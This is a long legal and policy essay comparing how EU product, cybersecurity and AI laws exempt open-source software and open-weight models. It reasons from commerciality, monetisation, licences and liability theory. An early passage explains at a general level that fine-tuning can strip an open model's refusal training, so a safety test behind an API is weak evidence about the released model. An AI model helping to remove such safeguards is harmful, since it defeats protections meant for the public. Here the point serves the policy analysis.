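# Commerciality or Risk as the Basis for Exempting Open Releases from Regulation

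## Open releases and the laws that exempt some of them

An open release is the publication of software or an AI model for anyone to download, use, change and pass on. Programmers have published software this way for decades, and much commercial software contains free components of this kind. More recently, companies and research groups have begun to publish large AI models on similar terms. Meanwhile, lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere have made the makers of software and AI responsible for security, documentation and the harm their products cause. Several of these laws exempt some open releases, but the criteria differ. Some rules exempt what people give away outside any business. Others withdraw the exemption once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, even if it is free.

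### What a developer publishes

Free and open-source software is published as source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. The definition in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of software and connected devices, also requires openly shared source code and a licence that grants all those rights. Anyone can therefore read how the program works, repair it and publish the repaired version.

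The list is longer for an AI model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts what a developer could publish into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the material the model first learns from and the smaller sets of examples and human preferences the developer later uses to adjust it. The code includes programs for preparing data, training the model and running the finished model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that hold what the model has learned.

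To run a model, a user needs its weights (the trained parameters), its architecture (the plan of how the parameters fit together) and code to run it. The user does not need the training data, which developers often keep private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Its licence may still forbid certain uses, in which case it is not a free and open-source licence.

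Definitions of openness based on source code fit AI models badly. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether a model's training data should count as its source code, or whether people would rather modify the model itself, and they leave the question open. They also distinguish models from systems. A chatbot is a system that contains a model and an interface, and perhaps a content filter and logs of what users do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate exemptions for open systems and open models.

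A developer cannot undo an open release, whether or not it is commercial. A developer who offers a model through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the developer's own servers, can filter requests, ban a customer or switch the model off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer loses these controls by releasing the model itself. Users can keep running a flawed version for as long as they like. The developer can publish a patch but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to refuse. Taking down the original file does not remove copies that others have already made.

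All of that is true of ordinary software too, but Seger and colleagues think models differ because their safeguards can be removed. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model, or continue training it on examples they choose, until it stops refusing or gains new abilities. In 2023 the group knew of no reliable way to prevent this. So a safety test that a model passes behind an API is weak evidence about the same model after release.

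Basdevant and colleagues argue that safety depends heavily on where and how people use a model, and that whoever builds a system on an open model can add safeguards as well as new risks. This is a fair point about careless users, but it does less to answer the worry about malicious ones, who will not add the safeguards.

### When duties begin, and on whom they fall

The EU regulates software and AI largely through product law, the same body of rules that covers toys and smart door locks. Duties begin when someone first supplies a product on the EU market, known in law as "placing on the market". *Article 2* of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

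Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product is on the market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, uses almost the same wording, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same definition for AI models. A company that gives away an app in order to sell a subscription alongside it has therefore placed the app on the market. A student who posts a program on a public code repository, with nothing to sell, ordinarily has not, and the repository's owner does not become a supplier merely by hosting the file. Software can thus be public without being on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act, though it is harder to say exactly where commercial activity starts.

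Once the product is on the market, most duties fall on its maker, called the manufacturer in the two product laws and the provider in the AI Act. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone develop it, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer may supply the product only if the design meets a list of security requirements and the manufacturer has working procedures for handling vulnerabilities. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects. As the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains, an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the maker was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If the injured person can find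 nobody in the EU to hold liable, a distributor becomes liable unless it names someone within a month.

Integrators, businesses that build someone else's open component into their own products, are responsible for the whole product, including the free parts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, they are expected to exercise due diligence on open components that were never on the market, for instance by checking a component's history of security updates or searching public databases of known flaws. They are also expected to report any flaw they find to the component's maintainers. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is also liable for damage from a defective component that it chose to integrate. Exempting the original developer therefore tends to shift responsibility to integrators rather than remove it.

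Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. With an open release, that could be any of thousands of people.

### Leaving a release out, or lifting some of its duties

One of the two ways lawmakers exempt an open release is a scope exclusion, which puts the release outside the law altogether. The Product Liability Directive, for example, leaves out free and open-source software that people write or give away without doing business. Someone injured by such software cannot sue the developer under the directive, which imposes liability without fault, but can still bring claims under national law for breach of contract or negligence.

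The Cyber Resilience Act reaches a similar result by defining the market to exclude software that its maker does not monetise. This leaves a wide gap, because many businesses depend on software that nobody sells. The Act therefore has an intermediate status, the open-source software steward, for foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. According to the European Commission, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They face no administrative fines if they fail to meet these obligations.

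The other technique keeps the release inside the law and lifts particular duties from it. The AI Act treats general-purpose AI models this way, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as it stood in July 2026, providers of such models have four main duties. They must

- keep technical documentation and hand it to the authorities on request,
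- give information about the model to businesses that want to build on it,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law,
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. This makes some sense, because these providers have already published part of what the documentation would contain. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities.

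A regulator has no file on an excluded release, no contact for it and no power under that law to ask for either, whereas the Commission can still contact the provider of a model with lifted duties. A developer who loses a scope exclusion, perhaps by adding a paid version, must comply with the entire law at once, but losing an exemption from particular duties, by itself, means writing two more documents.

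### Four conditions

Every exemption comes with conditions, and lawmakers have used four kinds: openness, commerciality, capability and intended use.

All of the EU's open-source exemptions require openness. It is the easiest condition to check, because anyone can read the licence and see which files are there on the day of release. The Cyber Resilience Act requires source code, while the AI Act's exception for models requires weights but not training data.

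Commerciality depends on the conduct of whoever makes the release, particularly monetisation, which means earning from the release through a price, tied paid services, or personal data that users must hand over for access. Whether a release is commercial can change even if its files do not, for example if a hobby project adds a profitable support plan in its fifth year.

A model's capability cannot be determined from its licence, so a law that depends on capability has to rely on tests or on a proxy such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The AI Act's exception for open models depends partly on capability, since it excludes models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

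*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service for a high-risk purpose, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk examples. An open program for sorting documents can therefore stay outside the Act until a company markets it for screening job applicants.

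The condition does not always depend on strict intent. From December 2026 the AI Act prohibits systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also those where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An open licence is no defence. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that introduced the ban, providers are expected to take only those corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. The law mentions open-source releases by name, evidently because a provider cannot correct copies on other people's computers.

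### The three EU laws

The table puts the exemptions side by side. The AI Act has two rows because its exemptions for models and for systems work differently.

| Law | Main duty | What is exempt | Conditions | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and handling of vulnerabilities | Free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise | Openness, commerciality | Reporting from 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
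| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, without proof of fault | Free and open-source software from outside commercial activity | Openness, commerciality | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Openly licensed models with public weights, from the two documentation duties only | Openness, capability | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
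| AI Act, systems | Duties that rise with the risk of the use | Systems under a free and open-source licence | Openness, intended use | 2 August 2026 in general; 2 December 2027 for many high-risk uses |

Some of these dates have changed. Several older guides give 9 December for the Product Liability Directive. A correction of May 2026 made the directive apply to products that reach the market "after 8 December 2026", so 9 December is the first day it covers. The AI Act's duties on model providers began a year before anyone could enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes that year as a period for providers to comply before the Commission's powers began. The later date for high-risk uses comes from the amended calendar in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

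The two product laws also interact. If a claimant shows that a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage in question, the court presumes that the product is defective. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore support a liability claim, but a claimant cannot rely on the Act's requirements when the software falls outside it.

### Two releases

Two invented cases show how differently a commerciality condition and a risk condition can treat the same release. In the first, a programmer sells a shopping-list app for two euros. The app syncs between phones, its source code is public under an open licence, and it could hardly hurt anyone. In the second, a non-profit laboratory that sells nothing publishes the weights of a general-purpose model under the same licence. The model is nearly as able as the best closed systems.

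A rule based only on commerciality regulates the app and exempts the model. The programmer has to meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and if a bug in the app wipes a customer's family photographs, the programmer owes compensation under the Product Liability Directive however careful the work was. The laboratory has no obligations under either law, provided that its work counts as non-commercial. A rule based only on capability regulates the model and exempts the app.

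The AI Act does not quite regulate models by capability alone, because its duties on models also apply only once a model is placed on the market, which implies a commercial activity. A laboratory wholly outside commerce could therefore argue that the capability condition never applies to it. Whether that argument would succeed depends on how broadly one reads "commercial". The policy question is whether a release's exemption should depend on whether the developer charges money or on what the model can do, and whether one rule can sensibly use both.

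## When a free release counts as commercial

Many open releases fall between an app given away to sell a subscription and a student's program with nothing to sell. The developer may sell support, run a paid server, accept donations or ask for personal details before the download, and the three EU laws treat these cases differently.

Most of the relevant tests are in the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty or an exemption on its own. A developer who relies on one therefore has a strong indication of how a court would decide, but no guarantee.

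### Three meanings of "commercial"

"Commercial" can describe the setting in which someone supplies a release, how they earn from it, or what the licence lets others do with it. A release can be commercial in one sense but not the others.

The broadest sense of "commercial" is supply in the course of business. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, defines this as providing goods in a business-related context, with or without payment. *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, repeats the definition. Authorities have to judge each case by how regularly the supplier supplies, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. A bank that publishes a free spreadsheet checker written by its staff is arguably acting in the course of business.

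Monetisation is narrower, because it covers only what the publisher earns from the release itself. If the bank earns nothing from the spreadsheet checker, it has not monetised the release.

A licence that forbids commercial use restricts the people who download the work, regardless of how much the publisher earns. For example, a hobbyist can forbid businesses to use a program, and a large corporation can let its competitors use its model for profit.

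The three laws treat business activity and monetisation differently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that supplies free and open-source software without monetising it is not engaged in a commercial activity, however large the company is. The AI Act applies the two tests separately. A provider has duties if it supplies a model in the course of business, but some of those duties are lifted if it does not monetise the model. The Product Liability Directive has only the broad test of commercial activity, with a price and personal data as its main signs. All three laws limit their open-source exemptions to releases under free and open-source licences.

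### Prices, services and donations under the Cyber Resilience Act

Recital 15 of the Act contains a list of signs that a supply is commercial. The plainest is a price. The others are

- charging for technical support beyond the actual costs,
- using the software as a platform to earn from other services,
- requiring users to let the maker process their personal data, for most purposes,
- accepting donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the software.

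Recital 18 adds the special rule for free and open-source software that nobody monetises.

The Commission approved the content of its final guidance on these points, document C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guidance as adopted, but according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, formal adoption has to wait until the text exists in all EU languages. The difference matters little because the guidance is not binding either way, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably still follow the guidance.

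The worked examples below come from the March draft. The law firms Orrick and Lewis Silkin report that the July text has the same rules on prices, personal data and donations. Orrick also reports that the treatment of free editions and optional support is unchanged.

To decide whether a supply is commercial, one must first identify the supplier. The European Commission looks for whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Someone who only contributes code is not responsible for the software, even with technical permission to change the project's files. A firm that installs someone else's open program for a customer, or sells support for it, does not become its manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the program.

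A supplier that charges for software, or for some of its features, is a manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties. Companies often publish a free "community" edition whose code is nearly identical to the edition they sell, but the Commission regards the two as separate products. The company is therefore the manufacturer only of the edition it sells. For the free edition, it has at most the lighter duties of an open-source software steward, and an individual who publishes both editions has no duties under the Act for the free one.

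The programmer with the two-euro shopping-list app could therefore post a free edition beside the paid one, and only the paid edition would have to meet the Act's security requirements. That looks arbitrary, since the same bug would be a compliance problem only in the paid edition. But if selling one edition brought the free one under the Act, companies would have a reason to stop publishing the free one.

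The test for paid support is whether users must buy it to get the software. In one of the Commission's examples, the publisher of a free command-line tool also sells training and installation help. The tool is not on the market, because anyone can download it without buying the help. In another example, an operating system has a paid version that includes technical assistance, and that version is on the market. Under recital 15, even support bundled with the software is not a sign of commercial activity if the price only recovers actual costs. The draft counts a developer's reasonable living expenses among those costs, so an individual can make a modest living from support without becoming a manufacturer.

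The Commission treats services sold through the software differently. Its examples include a free marketplace app through which people buy goods, and a free VPN (a program that routes a user's internet traffic through another server) whose users can pay for additional servers. Both are on the market, although nobody has to buy anything. Their publishers earn money through the program itself, unlike the publisher of the command-line tool, who earns it from training courses about the program. This distinction is workable for an app with a "buy" button, but much less clear for software that runs equally well with or without the publisher's paid server.

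Donations rarely make software commercial. A link to a donation page does not, and the Commission says this is true even if donations exceed the software's costs. This is more lenient than recital 15, which lists donations above cost among the signs of commercial activity. The Commission reconciles the two by citing another sentence in the recital, which excludes donations accepted without an intention to make a profit. A court might read the recital more strictly.

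A donation counts as commercial when it works as a price. If a developer gives security updates only to donors, the donors are paying for the software. The same applies if the source code is public but only donors get the ready-to-run program and guaranteed fixes. The Commission also looks for contractual benefits that go beyond the usual thank-yous, and for fundraising that aims at steady profit rather than at keeping the project going.

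A publisher also monetises software if it requires users to let it process their personal data as a condition of use. A free fitness app that demands data for targeted advertising therefore counts as being on the market. There is an exception for data that the publisher uses only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability (the software's ability to work with other software). The exception does not cover improving the product in general, so on its wording, a developer who requires users' data to make the next version more accurate is monetising the current version.

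Under recital 18, free and open-source software from a not-for-profit organisation is not considered to be on the market, even when it brings in money, if the organisation's structure ensures that all earnings after costs go to not-for-profit objectives. The Commission gives the example of an open-source browser that earns money from partnerships with search engines. An ordinary company with an identical browser and identical partnerships would be a manufacturer, so the outcome depends on the supplier rather than the release.

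### Commercial activity under the Product Liability Directive

The Commission's guidance applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Product Liability Directive gives less detail. Article 2(2) of the directive excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Under Recital 14, the directive still applies when someone supplies the software for a price, although the "or", read literally, would exclude a program that a hobbyist developed outside commerce and later sold. The exclusion evidently depends on how the software is supplied, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act.

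Besides money, recital 14 mentions only personal data as something software can be exchanged for, with the same exception for security, compatibility and interoperability. It does not mention paid support, donations or services sold through the software. The free VPN with paid servers is therefore clearly on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act but only probably covered by the directive, because a court would have to rely on the general idea of commercial activity. Putting software on an open repository does not make it commercial.

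The sentence about non-profit organisations is close to circular, because under it their supply of free software is in principle not business-related unless it occurs in the course of a commercial activity. The open-source browser with search-engine partnerships could therefore be exempt from the security rules while its publisher remains liable for the harm it causes. Because the rule is in a directive, each member state writes it into its own law, and national courts will apply it. Those courts can ask the Court of Justice for an interpretation, but only in a real dispute, and the process takes some years.

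In the draft guidance, the European Commission notes that the directive's recitals treat mere source code as information, not as a product. A company that sells source code must therefore comply with the Cyber Resilience Act but, according to the Commission, is not liable for that code under the directive. It may still be liable for ordinary fault under national law.

### Monetisation under the AI Act

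Monetisation matters less in the AI Act. A company that publishes a general-purpose model free of charge in the course of its business has placed the model on the market and so has the duties of a provider. It can use the open-source exception from the two documentation duties only if it does not monetise the model.

The exception supports this reading, because no provider would need it if unmonetised models were never on the market. The same free release can therefore be on the market under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

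Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a component loses the open-source exceptions if its provider charges for it or otherwise monetises it. Monetisation includes providing technical support or other services related to the component, and using personal data for anything other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing a component on an open repository is not monetisation in itself.

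Recital 103 of the AI Act resembles recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act but is stricter in two places. It has no allowance for paid support that only recovers costs, which the Cyber Resilience Act permits. It also refers simply to the use of personal data, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act refers to personal data that users must provide as a condition of use. Under a literal reading, a developer who collects usage data from volunteers might lose the AI Act's exception, though a court could reasonably hesitate to call that monetisation.

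The AI Act is more lenient in one respect, because it does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation. EU law defines these as businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than two million euros. A five-person studio can sell an open model to another five-person studio and keep the exception, but it loses the exception if it sells to a bank. Recital 103 has no counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act's rule for non-profit organisations, so a foundation that charges for its model appears to lose the exception.

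The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are also not binding, soften the rule on services. Paid extras do not count as monetisation if they are purely optional and the model is fully usable without them. Compulsory services count, as do dual licences that let academics use a model for free while businesses pay. The guidelines bring the AI Act's treatment of optional services close to the Cyber Resilience Act's, although the wording of recital 103 does not obviously require this.

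### The licence that forbids commercial use

Releasing a model for non-commercial use only, as many researchers do, disqualifies it from the AI Act's open-source exception. The exception requires a free and open-source licence, and a licence that shuts out businesses is not one. The July 2025 guidelines expressly exclude models restricted to non-commercial or research use. Models whose licences impose restrictions once a user's customer base passes a set size do not qualify either.

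Suppose two companies each publish a model that earns them nothing. One company's licence forbids commercial use, and the other's lets anyone build a business on the model. The first company must write technical documentation and prepare information for businesses that want to build on its model, even though the licence forbids most of them to do so. The second company does not have to write either document, even if its model ends up in a hundred commercial products.

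This result has a reasonable defence. An exemption for openness is meant for work that everyone can use, and a model that businesses may not use gives the public less. Companies also often choose a non-commercial licence so that they can sell permission for commercial use. But this defence does not fit the particular duties very well. If open providers are exempt from the documentation duties because they have already published much of the content, the same reason applies to a company that publishes the same files under a non-commercial licence.

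The effect can be harsher under the Cyber Resilience Act. Software under such a licence is not free and open-source software, so it falls under the general rule rather than the favourable one in recital 18. Under the general rule, a company can supply software commercially even if it earns nothing from it. A company that switches its free program from an open licence to a non-commercial one could therefore take on all the duties of a manufacturer. A hobbyist who does the same would probably still avoid these duties, because the general rule does not treat a hobby as a business.

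Software also falls outside the Act's definition of free and open-source software if only paying customers can see its source code. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that took part in the consultation, reports in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the Commission adjusted this point between March and July. The Commission accepted that common ways of sharing code, upstream with the original project or downstream with later users, can satisfy the definition.

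### One model published in four ways

An invented company shows how these rules work together. It is an ordinary for-profit business, and it publishes a general-purpose model with its weights, the information the AI Act requires, and the source code of a small program that runs the model. The model has no systemic risk, which would remove the AI Act's exception in any case. The company considers four ways of publishing:

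- free under an open licence, with nothing attached,
- free under the same licence, with optional paid hosting on the company's servers,
- under a dual licence, free for individuals and researchers but not for businesses,
- free under an open licence, but only for users who agree to let the company use their personal data for marketing.

| Variant | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
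|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing attached | Not on the market; the company may be a steward | Probably excluded | On the market; the two documentation duties fall away |
| Optional paid hosting | Download probably not on the market; a hosted service is not a product merely because users reach it remotely | Download probably excluded; hosted version covered | On the market; the two documentation duties probably fall away |
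| Dual licence | Full duties of a manufacturer | Strict liability | All four duties |
| Personal data | Full duties of a manufacturer | Strict liability | All four duties |

The AI Act explicitly regulates models. It is unsettled whether weights count as software under the other two laws, because the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses.

A free release with nothing attached is close to one of the Commission's examples, in which a company publishes a component it built for its own products, maintains it and charges nobody. In that example the company is the component's steward, not its manufacturer. It is unclear how much maintenance makes a company the steward of a model. Stewards provide support on a sustained basis, and the Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission did not exempt organisations whose support is only incidental.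 A company that uploads a model and answers a few questions about it each month cannot be sure whether it is a steward.

Liability for this release is less certain than the table can show. The company charges nothing and collects no personal data, so the signs of commercial activity in recital 14 are missing. But a claimant could argue that a business which publishes a model to raise its profile is acting in a business-related context, and that the directive has no rule like the Cyber Resilience Act's to override this. The better argument seems to be that recital 14 would hardly single out price and personal data if every free release by a company were commercial. Still, a careful company would want insurance until a court has agreed.

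Paid hosting is the hardest case. The company could compare itself to the publisher of the command-line tool, since anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine for free. A regulator could compare the company to the VPN's publisher, whose program counted as commercial even though paying for servers was optional. The answer probably depends largely on the program that comes with the model. If it runs the model locally and has no link to the company's servers, hosting is a separate business. If it opens with an invitation to switch to the paid service, the company is earning money through the software, as the VPN's publisher does.

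The paid service has to be assessed separately from the download. According to Lewis Silkin, the July guidance does not treat software as a product merely because users can reach it remotely, so the hosted model on its own generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Product Liability Directive does cover software used over a network, so a customer of the hosted version could claim under it. Under the AI Act, the company would rely on the July 2025 guidelines to keep its exception, because recital 103 refers to monetisation through services "related to the AI component", which surely include hosting the model.

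The dual licence is commercial under all three laws because the company charges a price and because the licence for individuals and researchers is not open, since it excludes businesses. The second reason also prevents the company from using the rule on community editions. If the free edition had been under an open licence, the company could have treated the two editions as separate products and left the free one outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

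Some companies publish a program under an open licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, and sell a second licence without this condition to businesses that want to keep their changes secret. The free edition is fully open and should be exempt under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act's treatment of a model licensed this way is harder to predict, because the exception applies to the model and the company sells the same model under other terms. The July 2025 guidelines list dual licences as a form of monetisation, though they are aimed at cases where a business has no choice but to pay. Here, any business can use the free edition if it accepts the condition.

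The three laws agree most closely on personal data, which they all treat as payment in almost the same words. It is less clear how they apply when a developer asks for a name and email address before someone downloads a model, which might be to build a mailing list or to keep out people under sanctions. A mailing list for marketing clearly counts as monetisation. Screening users looks more like security, but the exception covers improving the security of the software, which identity checks do not do. The July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act allow reasonable verification of users, but they have no force under the other two laws.

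A registration form may raise a separate problem under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's March draft requires the source code to be publicly available and not shared on a restricted or conditional basis. A form that everyone can complete in a minute may meet this requirement, but one that lets the company reject applicants probably does not.

### Why the source of the money does not count

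None of the four variants depends on who paid to develop the model. Under recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the circumstances and financing of development should not affect whether the supply is commercial. The stated reason is to keep a clear distinction between developing software and supplying it.

Open software depends on money from businesses. The European Commission lists grants, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws), sponsorship, service contracts and paid development work as common sources. In one of its examples, a manufacturer pays an individual developer to add a feature to an open project. The developer publishes the result for everyone, and the project still does not count as being on the market.

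If financing counted, a volunteer who maintains a widely used library could become a manufacturer because one company paid for a repair. The maintainer would have good reason to refuse the money, which would leave the library less secure. The project's status would also depend on facts outsiders cannot see, such as a private contract or a sponsor's motives, whereas every user and regulator can see a price or a compulsory data form. At the moment of supply, the publisher can also still decide what to attach to the release.

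The rule's weakness is that companies can profit from a release without monetising it. A company might publish a model to weaken a competitor that charges for one, to attract engineers, or to get programmers used to its tools. Recital 15 covers none of these. The Commission gives the example of a company that sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for its users. The libraries make the paid system more attractive, but they do not count as being on the market because the company does not monetise them.

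Counting such benefits would mean asking why a company published something, and few free releases by companies have no business motive. If these benefits are left out, though, a company with a large security budget can be exempt from security duties that a lone programmer has to meet for a two-euro app. The steward category makes up for some of this, since a company that keeps supporting its free software for commercial use still has a steward's lighter duties, which do not apply to individuals.

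## The argument for exempting non-commercial releases

Recital 14 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive gives one reason for leaving out non-commercial open-source software, which is to avoid hampering innovation or research. Lawyers and economists have added others. Someone who gives software away earns nothing from which to compensate the people it harms, and cannot control what others do with it after publication. These arguments support exemptions of different sizes. One of them protects a student who publishes a program but hardly helps a company that publishes a model for business reasons, and another has little to do with money at all. (A separate argument, from freedom of speech, comes mainly from American law.)

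### Strict liability without a sale

In contract law, consideration is whatever one party gives in return for the other's promise. The consideration argument for the exemption runs as follows:

- The law makes even careful manufacturers pay for harm from defects because they can spread the cost over all their customers through the price.
- Someone who gives a product away has no price to raise.
- The reason for strict liability therefore does not apply to a giver.

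*Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner 2024) traces the first step to Roger Traynor, a judge on the California Supreme Court. In a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler, Traynor argued that an injury weighs heavily on the consumer, while the manufacturer can easily insure against it and add the premium to the price, so that the public shares the loss. Almost twenty years later, he wrote the court's majority opinion adopting strict liability. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the EU's original Product Liability Directive of 1985, reasoned the same way. As Wagner describes it, the manufacturer in effect runs an insurance scheme and collects the contributions through its prices.

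Suppose the two-euro shopping-list app from the earlier example gains 10,000 new customers a year, and its bugs cost them a total of €2,000 a year in recovering lost files. If the programmer is liable, adding 20 cents to the price covers this. If the app is free, the programmer has to pay the €2,000 from a salary earned elsewhere, so liability only moves the loss from the users to another private individual.

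The security expert Bruce Schneier made a simpler version of the argument in *Software Liabilities and Free Software* (2008). He wrote that liability for software is part of a contract, and that free software involves no contract because the writer and the user are not seller and buyer. If the courts failed to see this, he added, lawmakers could pass a law like those that protect Good Samaritans. His argument works against a user who complains that a free program is bad, but not against a product liability claim, which has never depended on a contract between the two sides. Any natural person injured by a defective product can claim under the directive, including a bystander who never bought or installed anything.

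Critics of the draft Product Liability Directive said that strict liability for free software breaks the link between profit and liability, according to *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Consumer advocates replied that users who lose data suffer the same loss whether the software was proprietary or open. The advocates are right about the victim's need, but need alone does not show who should pay, and a volunteer without insurance is a poor choice.

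A second objection is that the law has not usually excused people from liability for being generous. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares free code to donated food and blood. He argues that charity made no difference to liability for harm at common law. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, for example, limits the liability of individual volunteers at non-profit organisations but not that of the organisations themselves. Choi concludes that donated code should be subject to liability under tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs. His history weakens the case for giving donors complete immunity. It is less of a problem for the consideration argument, which is only that a donor should not have to pay without being at fault.

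The strongest objection to this exemption is that some companies give software away to earn money elsewhere. According to the *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024), taking part in open projects works as marketing, because buyers look there for capable suppliers. A free program can build a large community whose members later become paying customers, and outside programmers do work the company would otherwise pay for. *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (2026) lists economic models in which openness raises profits, though only under certain conditions. In one, by Gambardella and von Hippel, companies that build on a product gain by making an open version of it, because they take business from the proprietary supplier and cut their own costs.

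A company that gives away a release but sells other products can insure the release and recover the premium by raising prices on those products, so the second step of the argument fails. For products in general, the directive can already cover free supply by a business. Recital 26 includes goods given away in a sponsoring campaign, because supplying them this way still has an economic or business character.

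The difficulty of tracing indirect benefits is still a fair reason for a simple rule based on price, but that reason is convenience, not the giver's inability to pay. The consideration argument therefore fits hobbyists best and gives little support to the Cyber Resilience Act's rule that software nobody monetises is not on the market, however large the company behind it. Wagner similarly reads the directive's exemption as a privilege for private developers, not for open-source software as a type of product. He even doubts that the directive needed the exemption, since the definition of supplying a product on the market already requires a commercial activity.

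A non-profit foundation falls between the two. It has no customers, but it may have a budget of millions and could buy insurance with its donors' money.

### Claims that survive the exemption

Having to rely on national contract or negligence law instead of the directive hurts an injured person most when the publisher was careful. If a programmer tested a free app properly and it still destroyed someone's files, the programmer would probably win a negligence case but could lose one under the directive. A programmer who knew about the bug and ignored it could lose either case.

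However, negligence is harder to prove. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Someone who sues over an exempt release cannot use these provisions and has to rely on national rules of evidence.

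The licence may also hinder claims, since essentially all software licences disclaim warranties and limit liability, according to Choi. Such terms cannot defeat a claim under the directive, which forbids them. For other claims, their effect depends on national law, and they would presumably count for less against a bystander who never accepted the licence.

The exemption makes no difference for some losses, because the directive does not by itself compensate privacy breaches, discrimination, purely financial loss, or damage to property that the owner uses only for work. A company whose accounting system fails because of a free library could not claim under the directive even if the library were a commercial product. The directive also allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably ones that do not rely on public revenue, for victims who can hold nobody liable.

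### Control before and after release

Another argument rests on the principle that whoever controls a risk should be responsible for it, which Wagner considers the main principle of the new directive. His example is the self-driving car, where the driver becomes a passenger and the manufacturer decides how the car behaves. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to weigh their full cost when it designs the car.

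An open release shifts control from the publisher to the integrator. The publisher does not know who has the files, cannot see how people use them and cannot recall them. An integrator chooses a particular version for a particular product. A company that adds a free video library to its baby monitors knows that the library will run in bedrooms and connect to the internet. It can test the library in the monitor, refuse to use it, or insure against its failure, whereas the library's author may never have heard of the monitor.

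This reasoning explains why both product laws, in recital 15 of the directive and Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act, make integrators responsible for free components. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which Choi quotes, the White House also took the position that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in someone else's commercial product.

The directive applies some of the same reasoning to paid components. It lets a manufacturer that buys a component from a small software company agree not to recover compensation from that company. This does not affect the injured person's rights, because the manufacturer is liable for the whole product.

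The control argument is weaker for what the publisher did before release. Until then, the publisher has complete control and can test the software, delay it, leave out a dangerous part or decide not to publish. The publisher then deliberately gives up this control and, as Seger and colleagues stressed for AI models, does so permanently. It would be strange if a person could escape responsibility for a decision by making it irreversible. If anything, a company that publishes its model's weights has more reason to check for dangers beforehand than one that hosts its model.

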